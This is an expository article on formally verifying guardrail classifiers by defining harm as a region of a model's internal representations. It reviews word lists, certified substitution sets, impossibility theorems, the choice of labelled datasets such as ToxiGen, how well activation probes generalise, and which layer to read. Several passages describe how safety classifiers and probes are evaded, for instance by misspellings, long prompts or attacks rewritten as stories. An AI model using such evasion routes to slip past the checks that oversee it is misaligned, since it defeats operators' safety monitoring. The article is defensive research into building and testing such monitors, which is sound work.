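# Specifying harmful behaviour as a region of a model's representations

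## What it means to specify harm, and why text does not supply a specification

A guardrail classifier is a model that scores the text passing to or from a language model and flags it as harmful when the score exceeds a threshold. Companies that run chatbots use these classifiers to stop harmful requests before they reach the model and harmful replies before they reach the user. Developers usually check a classifier by running it on labelled examples and counting the errors, or by paying people to attack it, which is called red-teaming. Both methods show only how the classifier handles the texts that were tried, and an attacker can write a different one.

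Formal verification uses mathematical reasoning instead of sampling to prove that a program behaves as required on every input in a given set. Engineers have proved an operating-system kernel correct in this way, and researchers have proved more modest properties of neural networks that classify images. Verifying a guardrail classifier would require a definition of harmful inputs that is precise enough for a machine to reason about. No known rule over strings of text defines a category such as toxicity with that precision. A recent line of work therefore defines harm over the numbers that a model computes from text, instead of over the text itself.

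### From a comment to a score

Suppose someone comments on a local news story, "People from that town are too stupid to vote." The comment contains no slurs or swearing, but most readers would still call it toxic.

A guardrail classifier handles it in two steps. The encoder, which in current classifiers means all the transformer layers, turns the comment into a representation: a vector of numbers, computed at a given layer and token position (a token is a word or a piece of one). The head then turns the vector into a score. It multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant called the bias, which gives a single number, the logit. Finally it passes the logit through the sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. In symbols, for a representation x, weights w and bias b:

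logit z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, and score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Real representations have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but this example uses two invented ones. Let the weights be 2 and −1 and the bias −0.5, and let the encoder map the comment to (1.2, 0.4). The logit is 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the score is 0.82, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 flags the comment. Suppose the writer then rewords the same insult as "Nobody from that town should get a ballot, and we all know why." If the encoder maps this version to (0.3, 0.9), the logit is −0.8 and the score is 0.31, so the classifier does not flag it.

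The sigmoid always rises when the logit rises, so a threshold τ on the score is equivalent to a threshold of ln(τ/(1 − τ)) on the logit. For τ = 0.5, the logit threshold is zero.

### What a verifier needs

A verification query consists of a set of inputs and a description of the outputs that would count as failure. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) describes how the verifier then determines whether any input in the set produces such an output. The answer is conventionally labelled SAT (satisfiable) if one does, and the verifier can often supply that input. Otherwise the answer is UNSAT. For a guardrail, failure is a harmful text that scores at or below the threshold, so SAT means that the set contains a point the classifier misses, and UNSAT certifies that it contains none. Faster verifiers that use approximations may also return "unknown".

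If the set consists of the two comments about the town, the answer is SAT, with the ballot comment as the counterexample. If only the first comment is included, the answer is UNSAT, which is correct but not very informative, because a certificate is only as informative as the set it covers.

A specification therefore has to supply a set of inputs and a required output, both defined independently of the system being judged. If we defined a toxic comment as one that the classifier being tested scores above 0.5, any classifier would pass. Even one that never flagged anything would pass, because no comment would count as toxic.

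For images, researchers can easily define a usable set. They take a photograph of a stop sign, let every pixel become slightly lighter or darker, and require the network to give the same answer throughout the set. Every point in the set is an image that a person would still recognise as a stop sign. Text has no comparable set, because a word can't be varied by small amounts as a pixel's brightness can.

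*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) defines a formal specification as sound if it admits only what its author intended, and complete if it admits everything its author intended. For harmful text, a sound set contains only harmful texts and a complete set contains all of them. All the attempts to define harm in text can be judged by these two criteria.

### Word lists

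The oldest attempt to specify harm is a list of forbidden words. As a formal rule, it can be enforced perfectly. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) point out in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that a simple machine can check a text for a banned phrase in one step per character. The rule can also use a little context, for instance by banning a word unless a certain second word directly follows it.

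But a word list defines only the set of texts that contain its words. A list that includes "stupid" catches the first comment about the town, but it also catches "I made a stupid mistake, sorry". It misses the ballot comment, which contains no word that anyone would think to list. A writer can also evade the list by misspelling a listed word or swapping a letter for a digit. The list is neither sound nor complete as a definition of toxicity, and lengthening it to catch more toxic comments also catches more harmless ones.

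### Every rewording of one sentence

A second idea is to start with a sentence whose label people agree on and add every sentence that means the same. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) made this idea precise in a form that later work built on. It fixed a list of permitted substitutes for each word in a sentence. The input set was every sentence formed by choosing one permitted word at each position, and the required output was the original sentence's label.

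Such sets are enormous. A twenty-word comment with five options per word has 5²⁰ variants, or about 95 trillion. In the film reviews that Jia and colleagues used, the median was 10³¹ variants per review and the maximum 10²⁷¹. They used interval bound propagation to avoid checking each variant separately. At each position, they took the vectors of all the permitted words and recorded the lowest and highest value in each coordinate, which gives a box containing every option. They then calculated lower and upper bounds for each unit of the network from the bounds on the layer before. If the range of outputs lay entirely on the correct side of the decision boundary, every variant was classified correctly. The box also contains vectors that belong to no word, so the method can fail to certify a review whose variants are all classified correctly, but it never certifies a review with a misclassified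 variant.

They also trained networks to make these bounds tight. When an adversary picked the substitutions, these networks classified 75% of the film reviews correctly, compared with 35% for a model trained on extra reworded examples and 8% for a normally trained model. A follow-up, *SAFER* (2020), kept the same kind of input set but replaced the intervals with a statistical argument based on many random substitutions.

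So verification over text is possible, but what the set means has to be established separately. The lists of substitutes came from earlier work by Alzantot and colleagues, who took up to eight of each word's nearest neighbours in a vector space adjusted to keep antonyms apart, and used a language model to discard swaps that made the text much less natural. Human judges had found that the resulting sentences usually kept their label. That is good empirical evidence for the lists, but it is not part of the proof.

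The more serious limitation is that the set is tied to one sentence. The set for "People from that town are too stupid to vote" includes versions with "village" or "dumb", but not the ballot comment, which has a different length and structure. The set therefore specifies only that these near copies are toxic if the original is, and leaves open which comments are toxic in the first place.

### Small balls around word vectors

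Much of the verification literature on language directly applies the method used for images instead of using word lists. A network represents each word as a vector. The method draws a small ball around that vector, containing every vector whose coordinates all differ from it by at most some radius ε, and requires the network to give the same answer for all of them. This is mathematically convenient, but the radius doesn't correspond to anything in the language. A vector halfway between "town" and "village", for example, usually isn't the vector of any word. Casadio and colleagues observe that only a tiny fraction of the vectors in such verified regions correspond to valid sentences, which is one form of what they call the embedding gap. Shrinking the balls makes them easier to certify but leaves even fewer sentences inside.

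The idea is strongest when someone first shapes the vector space so that related words lie close together. Chen, Ladner and colleagues did this for toxicity detection in *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2026, first circulated in 2025). They started with a public list of offensive words and trained the word vectors on pairs. For a related pair at distance d, the training penalty was αd, which pulls the two words together. For an unrelated pair, it was max(0, m − d), which pushes them apart until the distance is at least m. In the toxicity experiment, α was 20 and m was 0.5. A further round of training did the same for ordinary synonyms. They then froze the vectors and trained a small transformer on top of them to separate neutral social media comments from offensive or hateful ones.

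The certification then went sentence by sentence:

1. Put a ball of radius ε around the vector of each word, and compute an outer bound on everything the network could output for any combination of points in the balls.
2. Search for the largest ε at which this bound still proves that the prediction cannot change.
3. For each of a set of common toxic terms, find the 50 nearest neighbours in the vector space, and take the largest distance that occurs as the radius needed to cover equivalent terms.
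4. Certify the sentence if the provable radius is at least as large as the needed one.

The model classified 95% of test comments correctly, and the method certified half of the 50 sentences examined. Because the bound in the first step is approximate, the method may have failed to certify some sentences that are just as stable. In a separate comparison, Chen and colleagues trained two models on identical word vectors, adding reworded toxic comments to the training data of one. Although both models had a test accuracy of 91%, 44% of sentences were certified for the model trained with the reworded comments and 0% for the other.

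These are real guarantees about toxicity, but they are for a network with only three transformer blocks and word vectors of eight coordinates. Chen and colleagues left out BERT, a 2018 language model that is small by present standards, because verifying it was intractable. The largest provable radius was about 0.006, in a space where the coordinates span about 1.7. It is also unclear whether the result applies to unseen text, because the paper describes the 50 sentences as held-out data in one place and as a sample of the training data in another.

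The balls can also contain words and symbols that have nothing to do with toxicity. Chen and colleagues list the 50 nearest neighbours of one common insult and judge most of them to be related to toxicity, but the nearest of all is the padding marker, a meaningless filler that brings short inputs up to a standard length. The list also includes a semicolon, a plus sign, an exclamation mark and the words "shy", "pack" and "pick". A certificate for a comment containing that insult therefore also covers the same comment with a semicolon in place of the insult, and guarantees that the classifier will still call it toxic. If the insult was the only toxic thing in the comment, that answer is wrong. Because distance is symmetric, the opposite error is possible too. If the balls surround punctuation marks as well as words, a certificate of the same radius for a harmless comment containing a semicolon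 also covers the version with the insult in place of the semicolon, and guarantees that the classifier will call it "not toxic".

The guarantee is therefore that a prediction will stay the same when individual words are replaced by anything nearby, even if the prediction was wrong to begin with. This is useful against a user who disguises a known swear word, but not against the ballot comment. It also depends on somebody having supplied both the sentence and the list of bad words.

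### Written policies

People have definitions of harm that cover the ballot comment. A platform's rule might be "do not demean people because of where they come from", and a moderator will apply it to both comments about the town and to many others that nobody foresaw. A written policy therefore has far better coverage than a word list or a ball. But a verifier cannot use it, because a verifier needs a set, and the policy defines one only through a reader's understanding of it.

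Researchers who verify computer programs face the same problem, because they also start from requirements in plain language. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) concludes that the user has to read the formal version and check that it matches the intention, because natural language has no formal semantics and only the user knows what was meant. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* agrees that no automatic check can establish the match. Amster and Baker (2026), in *claimcheck*, test an indirect check in which one model translates the formal statement back into English without having seen the requirement, and a second model judges whether the two English texts describe the same guarantee. This can catch mistakes, but it still compares one English text with another.

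Programmers can state mathematically that a list must be sorted, and a user can recognise a correct formula for it, but nobody has produced a formula over characters and words that would let moderators define "demeans". If a second language model read the policy and its verdicts served as the definition, they would form an exact set of texts. However, that set would reflect the second model's mistakes, and the verifier would have to reason through another large network to prove anything about it.

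### Whether a theorem rules the project out

Each attempt so far has failed for its own reasons, so a better one might still succeed. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that none can. In June 2026, NIST announced the result as a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust against adversarial prompts. If that holds for every policy, it would seem impossible to specify harm precisely and prove that a guardrail enforces the specification.

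*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, adapts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Its argument begins with a policy that blocks infinitely many prompts and a checker that accepts only true statements that have a proof it can verify.

1. Choose a number n, and for a blocked prompt x consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n".
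2. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. Infinitely many prompts are on the blocked side, so the statement is true for infinitely many of them.
3. Suppose the checker could confirm the statement for one of them. Then a program could search through all blocked prompts and all proofs until it found a confirmed case, and output that prompt.
4. Only the number n varies in this search program, and writing n down takes about log₂ n bits. For large n the program is therefore shorter than n. Yet it outputs a prompt that, according to the checker, no program so short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker never confirms any of these true statements.

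The unprovable truth is about the length of computer programs and has no bearing on whether a prompt is harmful or whether a guardrail can recognise it. If a million random letters were appended to the comment about the town, perhaps nobody could prove that the shortest program for producing the result is long, but any reader could still see the insult at the front. Every prompt x in the argument also comes from the set that the policy blocks, and the search program has to be able to enumerate that set. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the proof lacks the necessary step from "no checker can prove this fact about x" to "x gets through".

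Taken literally, the conclusion is also false for some policies. A guardrail that blocks everything lets no adversarial prompt through, and a policy that only bans listed phrases can be enforced without error. Vassilev's version for prompts of limited length does not avoid this problem, because the blocked prompts then form a finite set that a guardrail could in principle look up. Vassilev is right that no organisation could test all of them, but only because doing so would take too much time and computation.

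Amer and colleagues prove the result promised in the NIST announcement, under conditions they state. Their theorem concerns outputs and assumes a model that can produce any finite string. A guard that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one then exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can correctly determine whether any given string is forbidden. One direction follows almost immediately, because a perfect guard would itself be such an algorithm. If the policy is undecidable, every guard errs on infinitely many strings, and every guard that stops all forbidden outputs also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. Their undecidable policies include forbidding every false sentence of arithmetic and forbidding every program that would perform some harmful action when run. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) had earlier used the same kind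 of reasoning about programs in *LLM Censorship*, with the caveat that it does not strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is finite. Infinitely many errors can still be rare. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed distribution of outputs there is a guard that stops everything forbidden and almost never blocks anything permitted, though no general method produces it.

A different limit comes from cryptography. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) construct language models for which no efficient filter can tell adversarial prompts from innocent ones, assuming that standard cryptography is secure. The obstacle here is computing time. The result shows that such models can exist, but it doesn't settle whether an efficient filter could work for any particular deployed model.

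The theorem starts from a given set of forbidden strings, so toxicity is not, and could not be, among the policies it shows to be undecidable. As Amer and colleagues put it, a policy becomes a well-defined set only once someone specifies it. The impossibility results apply after that step, which text-based approaches have failed to take, so they neither rule out a specification of toxicity nor provide one. Vassilev's practical advice is to keep searching for new attacks and keep updating the guardrails, and the long record of successful attacks is enough to support it without the theorem.

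A classifier that flags everything, such as the block-everything guard, provably satisfies a specification that lists only what must be flagged. We therefore have to assess separately how often a classifier flags harmless text.

### From text to representations

Even if no rule over strings captures toxicity, people can still point to toxic texts, and the newer approach starts from such examples. It runs comments that people have labelled toxic through a model and records the representation of each. A network trained on language tends to give texts with similar meanings similar representations, so the recorded points may gather in one part of the space. The ballot comment may land near the first comment about the town even though the two share few words. One can then draw a region around the points, require that everything inside it be flagged, and give the region to a verifier. *Beyond Red-Teaming*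 (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to guardrail classifiers.

Specifying harm as a region of a model's representations solves two problems. The region is an exact set with a required output, and the proof only has to cover the head, because the region is defined on the output of the transformer layers. Chen and colleagues could not carry a proof through those layers in a model the size of BERT. However, when the representations come from the classifier's own encoder, the specification is no longer fully independent of the system it is used to check, because an encoder that misrepresents a comment also affects where the region is placed.

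A certificate obtained in this way hangs at the end of a chain with four links:

1. The concept of harm, as people understand it or as a policy words it.
2. The examples, which are the texts somebody chose to stand for the concept.
3. The region, which is a shape somebody drew around the representations of those examples.
4. The classifier, which must score every point of the region above the threshold.

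A proof covers only the last link. The others require judgement and measurement to establish whether the examples represent the concept and whether the region includes similar texts and excludes harmless ones. If the collection consisted of cake recipes by mistake, a verifier could still return UNSAT, and the proof would be valid.

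## Choosing the examples that stand for the harm

A region drawn around examples contains only the information about harm that those examples supply. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that their samples "serve as the empirical definition of harmful behavior". Replacing the samples changes what the verifier proves, even if the classifier and the proof method stay the same. Whoever picks these construction examples therefore decides what a certificate covers, starting with which kinds of harm it includes.

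### Which harms the examples cover

Kezins and colleagues took 10,000 harmful records from *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022), a dataset of 274,186 toxic and benign statements about minority groups. The dataset does not cover self-harm, privacy or weapons, so those harms have no region and no certificate. Even if the verifier returned UNSAT for the ToxiGen region, the classifier might still miss every request for bomb-making instructions. Kezins and colleagues list this gap first among their limitations.

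The examples are also narrower than the word "toxicity" suggests. ToxiGen covers 13 groups: Black, Asian, Native American, Latino, Jewish, Muslim, Chinese, Mexican and Middle Eastern people, LGBTQ+ people, women, people with mental disabilities, and people with physical disabilities. Hartvigsen and colleagues wanted hatred that is hard to detect, and 98.2% of the statements contain no profanity or slurs. The comment "People from that town are too stupid to vote" targets none of the 13 groups, and a string of swear words aimed at one person would be just as unusual in the dataset. Either comment could still fall inside the region if the encoder represents all contempt similarly, but that has to be measured.

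The classifiers learned from much broader data. Kezins and colleagues built three of them, on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and trained them all on AEGIS 2.0. This is a collection of 34,248 prompts and exchanges for which Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis2.0*, defined 12 core categories of harm and 9 finer ones. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, used 14 categories for a collection of questions and answers. A few rows show how the three datasets differ:

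| Harm | ToxiGen | AEGIS 2.0 | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatred of a group | 13 groups | Hate/Identity Hate | Hate Speech, Offensive Language |
| Self-harm | none | Suicide and Self Harm | Self-Harm |
| Privacy | none | PII/Privacy | Privacy Violation |
| Weapons | none | Guns/Illegal Weapons | Drug Abuse, Weapons, Banned Substance |
| Malware | none | Malware | no separate category |
| Animal abuse | none | no separate category | Animal Abuse |

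Neither of the broader lists has a separate category for chemical or biological weapons, so anyone who wants a certificate for that harm would have to collect the examples themselves.

A listed category can also have very few examples. Ghosh and colleagues say that AEGIS 2.0 needs more examples of threats and of sexual content involving minors. No one can be sure of listing every category in advance, either. When none of the 12 core categories fitted a text, annotators could describe the harm in their own words, and the 9 finer categories came from those descriptions.

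Some classifiers can partly make up for a missing category because they read a written policy along with the text. Ghosh and colleagues tested this on four categories absent from training: financial, legal and medical advice, and sexual or otherwise unsuitable requests to image generators. Their classifier reached F1 scores between 0.70 and 0.90 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, where 1 is best). A written policy cannot extend a region, which is a fixed set of points, so adding a harm means adding examples of it and redrawing the region.

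### Who judged the examples

One might expect people to have read the ToxiGen statements and labelled them. For most of the dataset, Hartvigsen and colleagues worked in the opposite direction:

1. For each group, they collected toxic sentences from hate forums and Reddit, and benign ones from blogs and news articles. They enlarged both pools with the best sentences that the language model GPT-3 produced in response.
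2. They drew five sentences at random from one pool and joined them into a list, which served as the prompt.
3. GPT-3 continued the list with a new sentence.
4. The new sentence received the label of its prompt.

For about 5% of the dataset they added a procedure called ALICE, which steers GPT-3 towards sentences that a toxicity classifier gets wrong.

GPT-3 did not always follow a toxic prompt with a toxic sentence. When people rated 8,960 of the generated sentences, they judged only 58% of those made from toxic prompts without ALICE to be toxic, and 67% of those made with it. They agreed with the benign labels more often, at 90% and 93% respectively. The 94.5% reported in the ToxiGen abstract is the share of toxic sentences that raters also considered hate speech. If the 10,000 records that Kezins and colleagues used resemble the rest of ToxiGen and carry the prompt's label, about 4,000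 of them end in a sentence that raters would not have called toxic.

The raters also disagreed with one another. Hartvigsen and colleagues had three people rate each of 792 test sentences and grouped the ratings into toxic, ambiguous and non-toxic. All three raters agreed on 55% of the sentences, and two agreed on another 38%. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.46. Ji and colleagues report 82% agreement on whether an exchange in BeaverTails is safe, and Ghosh and colleagues report about 74% for AEGIS 2.0. These percentages are not directly comparable because the raters had different tasks, but all three datasets contain many texts on which careful people disagree.

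A region built from these labels also reflects what the particular raters knew and objected to, and other raters might have answered differently. Of the 51 people who rated ToxiGen sentences, 57% were White, and 49% described themselves as left-leaning or very left-leaning, compared with 22% on the right. All 12 AEGIS 2.0 annotators lived in the United States. The ToxiGen raters judged a message thanking "MGTOW" harmless, and Hartvigsen and colleagues think they probably did not recognise this as the name of a misogynistic group.

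One remedy is to use only the examples that everyone agreed on. This improves soundness by keeping out more harmless texts, but it loses some completeness because people tend to disagree about subtle insults. AEGIS 2.0 labels ambiguous texts "Needs Caution", and anyone drawing a region from it must decide whether to include them. Strict filtering also leaves far fewer examples. *Hate Speech Targets Detection in Parler using BERT* (2023) started from ToxiGen's human-rated training sample and removed sentences with a toxicity score below 4 out of 5 or with disagreement between raters. Only 1,608 remained, which may be too few for some ways of drawing a region in a space with thousands of dimensions.

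### What the label applies to

ToxiGen was built by having GPT-3 continue lists of sentences. Kezins and colleagues treat its records as conversations, with the list as the user's prompt and the continuation as the model's reply. They publish two harmful records that their classifiers failed to flag. In one, the prompt is a list of demeaning remarks about women, and the reply is an innocuous comment about news articles from the Philadelphia area. In the other, the prompt insults Chinese people, and the reply repeats one of the stereotypes before going off topic.

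Whether the first record is harmful depends on what one is judging, because the prompt is clearly harmful but the reply on its own clearly isn't. Ji and colleagues judged question and answer together, and counted a pair as safe if the answer defused the risk in the question. By that rule, annotators could reasonably disagree about a reply that ignores the insults. Ghosh and colleagues had people label whole conversations and applied each label to the conversation's prompt. If the conversation was unsafe, they used a majority vote of three language models to decide whether the reply was unsafe too, since it might have been a refusal.

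Labelling replies separately made Ghosh and colleagues' classifier much better at judging replies. When they trained it on the conversation labels instead, its F1 score on replies fell from 0.75 to 0.51 on one benchmark and from 0.79 to 0.52 on another. It had learned from the conversation labels to treat refusals of harmful requests as harmful.

The same confusion can affect a region. Suppose a company wants to certify a classifier that reads only replies. If the construction examples are replies labelled according to their prompts, the region will include the representation of a harmless remark about Philadelphia, and the specification will require the classifier to flag it. If the classifier reads whole exchanges, the label is easier to defend, because the insults are part of the input. The people who label the examples should therefore see exactly the text the classifier will read. Labelling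 mistakes can also change the verifier's result, since a single construction example that scores too low is enough to produce SAT.

### Whether one source can stand for others

Harmful examples from one source also share other features. ToxiGen's statements are short, come from a single language model, and all mention social groups. The region might capture these features along with the hatred or instead of it. Most of the evidence on this question comes from probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's representations while the model's weights stay fixed.

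Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They trained each probe on benign everyday instructions from Alpaca and one malicious dataset, either questions from BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions. Accuracy was above 98% on unseen records from the same two datasets, but they report that it fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on data from other sources.

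In the detailed results, accuracy fell by only 4 to 21 points on Dolly, another set of benign instructions, but by 56 to 99 points on the harmful requests in HarmBench and AdvBench. The Llama-3.1-8B probe trained with ForbiddenQuestions detected 7.5% of the requests in HarmBench and 15.2% of those in AdvBench. The probes had thus mostly learned to classify unfamiliar text as benign.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues used a language model to turn harmful requests into harmless ones with the same form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original requests classified only 8% to 37% of these versions as benign. On rephrased versions of the same harmless content, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100% on the two datasets tested. The probes also wrongly classified as harmful 40% to 80% of innocent questions containing alarming words, such as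 how to "kill" a computer process.

These experiments show that probes trained on this data relied heavily on wording, but not that the representations lack information about harm. In each training set, all the benign examples came from one collection and all the malicious ones from another. A probe could therefore classify every training example correctly by recognising its collection, without using information about harm even if the representations contained it.

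David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, trained probes on much more varied data. They used 13 datasets of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), other attacks and ordinary chat, and tested the probes on each dataset after training them on the others. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious text scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 81% on HarmBench and 98% on AdvBench, the two benchmarks on which the performance of Wang and colleagues' probes had dropped sharply. Across three models and nine datasets with malicious texts, the AUC ranged from 80% to 99%. A short instruction asking the model to classify the text raised the AUC by up to about 4 points on average.

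The measure explains part of the contrast. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can do well even if its threshold is badly placed for a new source. When David and Fomin set the threshold to allow 1% false alarms, the Llama probe caught 24% of HarmBench and 78% of AdvBench. The lowest result for any model and dataset was 2%. These figures are more relevant to a region, which has a fixed edge and does not rank texts. The Llama figures are still better than Wang and colleagues' results for the same model and benchmarks when training used ForbiddenQuestions, which suggests that variety in the data also helped.

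Using a variety of datasets does not remove the problem. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared random splits with holding out whole datasets, using 18 datasets and 105,000 samples. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so here too the label could often be predicted from the source. According to David and Fomin's summary, AUC was 8 to 16 points lower when the test dataset was missing from training.

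Google DeepMind met the same difficulty with probes for its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One standard design missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of attacks buried in very long prompts. Adding long prompts to the training data cut the miss rate on long prompts to 1%, at 22 times the training cost. A redesigned probe missed 3% without training on long prompts, but it still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and diverse training data to generalise broadly.

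The most encouraging figures come from Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They used an automated system for attacking models to generate conversations, then changed one condition at a time between training and testing: which model produced the conversation, whether its software tools were real or simulated, or whether the requests were open or disguised. Their score runs from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect detection and counts only thresholds with at most 10% false alarms. In five of six comparisons, the score changed by no more than 0.012, and the largest loss was 0.029.

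All those conversations came from one campaign with shared goals and methods. When Alfano and colleagues trained a probe only on campaign data and tested it on conversations from real use and from outside vendors, it scored 0.698, compared with 0.937 on new campaign data. Training on a mixture of the sources raised the outside score to 0.836 and lowered the campaign score by 0.007. The mixed training set was slightly smaller than the campaign-only set, so the gain came from the sources, not the amount of data. A single language-model procedure labelled both the training and the test data, so any error it makes consistently would not show up in these scores.

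The studies' findings are more consistent than their headline numbers. Detectors continued to perform well when new texts came from the same process as the training texts, even if individual settings changed. Their performance dropped when the texts came from a different process, and dropped most when the training data had only one source for each label.

The classifiers that Kezins and colleagues trained on AEGIS 2.0 carried over to a new source, ToxiGen. On 200 ToxiGen records, their AUC was 82% for GPT-2, 96% for BERT and 99% for Llama-3.1-8B. But Kezins and colleagues built the regions from ToxiGen and tested them on other ToxiGen records, so their results don't show whether the regions also contain toxic comments from other sources.

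A region is likely to be more sensitive than a probe to the source of its examples. A probe is trained to separate harmful from harmless examples, so it can ignore features that don't distinguish them. A region drawn only around harmful examples has no harmless ones for comparison, so it reflects everything the harmful examples have in common, including length, topic and phrasing. A toxic comment could fall outside the region just because it is written in a different style.

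### Holding out whole sources and categories

The usual check is to set aside some records at random and see whether the region contains them. With ToxiGen, this is a very easy test. The prompts for each group draw on the same small pool of sentences, so when the records include the prompts, a held-out record will almost certainly repeat sentences from the construction examples. A more demanding procedure would go as follows:

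1. Decide whether the classifier will read prompts, replies or whole exchanges, and have people label that unit. Keep the individual votes, so that a region built from unanimous examples can be compared with one that includes disputed ones.
2. List the harms that the certificate is meant to cover and collect examples of each from several sources. Where possible, take harmless texts from the same sources, so that style does not give away the label.
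3. Group related records before dividing the data. Records that share prompt sentences, a template or an original conversation should stay together. *When Benchmarks Lie* merged two datasets for its tests because both used the same password-protection prompts.
4. Leave out one source, draw the region from the others, and count how many of the missing source's harmful and harmless texts fall inside. Repeat this for every source.
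5. Do the same for each category of harm. Categories overlap, so remove every record that carries the missing label, including those that carry other labels too. In BeaverTails, for example, discrimination and hate speech often occur together.
6. Report each result separately. David and Fomin found that asking Llama to read the message carefully barely changed the average AUC, but the average concealed a fall from 83% to 63% on one dataset.
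7. Keep one source out of all these rounds and use it only after every other choice is final. Kramár and colleagues similarly chose their thresholds on different kinds of data from those in the final test.

If the region misses examples from a new source of a harm it already covers, the original examples were too uniform, and more varied ones may help. If it misses a whole category, the certificate should not mention that category until someone has added examples of it. If the region contains most of an unseen category, it is worth checking whether it is so large that it also contains harmless texts.

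ToxiGen would allow a version of this test without new data. One could leave out every record about women, draw the region from the other 12 groups, and count how many of the omitted records it contains. Related groups, such as Mexican and Latino or Chinese and Asian, would have to be left out together. If the region missed most of the insults aimed at women, there would be little reason to expect it to contain an insult aimed at the people of a town.

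## Choosing the model and layer that supply the representations

A model has to turn each construction example into a vector. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and computes a vector for every token at every layer, so a 20-token comment yields 640 to choose from. The choice of vector determines which comments lie close together, and so which unseen comments a region drawn around the examples will contain. It also determines how much of the classifier a proof has to cover.

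### The vector that the head reads

Kezins and colleagues used the vector that the classifier's head receives, which is the last layer's output at a single token. For BERT they took the first token, a special marker that serves as a summary of the text and whose vector can depend on every other token. For GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B they took the final token. In these models a token's vector can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the final token's vector can reflect the whole text. In "People from that town are too stupid to vote", for example, the vector at "town" would be the same if the sentence went on to praise those people.

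With this choice the proof only has to cover the head, whereas with a region at an earlier layer it would also have to cover the transformer layers after that one. A developer can avoid that by building a classifier whose head reads the earlier layer directly. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes a detector of harmful behaviour by AI agents that reads layer 22 of the 36 in Qwen3-4B. Deleting the 14 later layers would reduce the model's computation by about 39%.

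Measurements on general-purpose models are evidence against another claim by Kezins and colleagues, that the last layer holds the most information about the text. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, trained a linear probe on each layer of Qwen3-4B. The F1 score, averaged over seven safety benchmarks, peaked at about 79% in the middle layers and was lower at the end. The agent detector's score likewise fell from 80.9 at layer 22 to 79.0 at the last layer. The best layer also varies within a model family. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) places it past the midpoint in the Llama-3.2 models but slightly before the midpoint in Llama-3.1-8B.

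Jiao and colleagues attribute the decline to the model's last layers turning meaning back into a prediction of the next word. That explanation does not apply to the classifiers that Kezins and colleagues built. They retrained the encoders together with the head (BERT and GPT-2 in full, Llama through a small set of added weights), so the last layer is trained for classification and no longer has to predict a word. They report no comparison of layers, which leaves open whether an earlier one would have given a better region.

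Jiao and colleagues average the vectors of all tokens instead of picking one. The average can be computed at any point while a reply is being written, and their detector worked on unfinished text without extra training. But averaging can dilute a short insult in a long message. In a 1,000-token prompt, a 20-token insult makes up only 2% of the average.

### Comparing layers and models

Developers can also read the vectors from a chat model that is already running. The check is then almost free: Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, measured 0.18 milliseconds for theirs, against 59 for a separate guardrail model. They also compared layers. For each of the 14 harm categories in BeaverTails, they trained a classifier bounded by two flat planes on the vectors from one layer, and then averaged the accuracies:

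| Model | Layers tested | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Rank correlation with depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 8 | 81.2% (layer 4) | 89.0% (layer 28) | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Instruct | 9 | 91.0% (layers 4 and 24) | 98.5% (layer 30) | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 9 | 92.8% (layer 12) | 95.6% (layers 4 and 20) | −0.21 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2 | 87.4% (layer 20) | 88.1% (layer 24) | not reported |

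Uehara and colleagues conclude that the model matters more than the layer, with a spread of about 8 percentage points between models and about 3 between layers. Their detailed figures support the 3-point spread only for the base model, which was not trained to follow instructions. In the two Qwen models that were, the best and worst layers are 7 to 8 points apart. Size does not explain the gap between models, because gpt-oss-20b is the largest of the four and scored below both 9B models.

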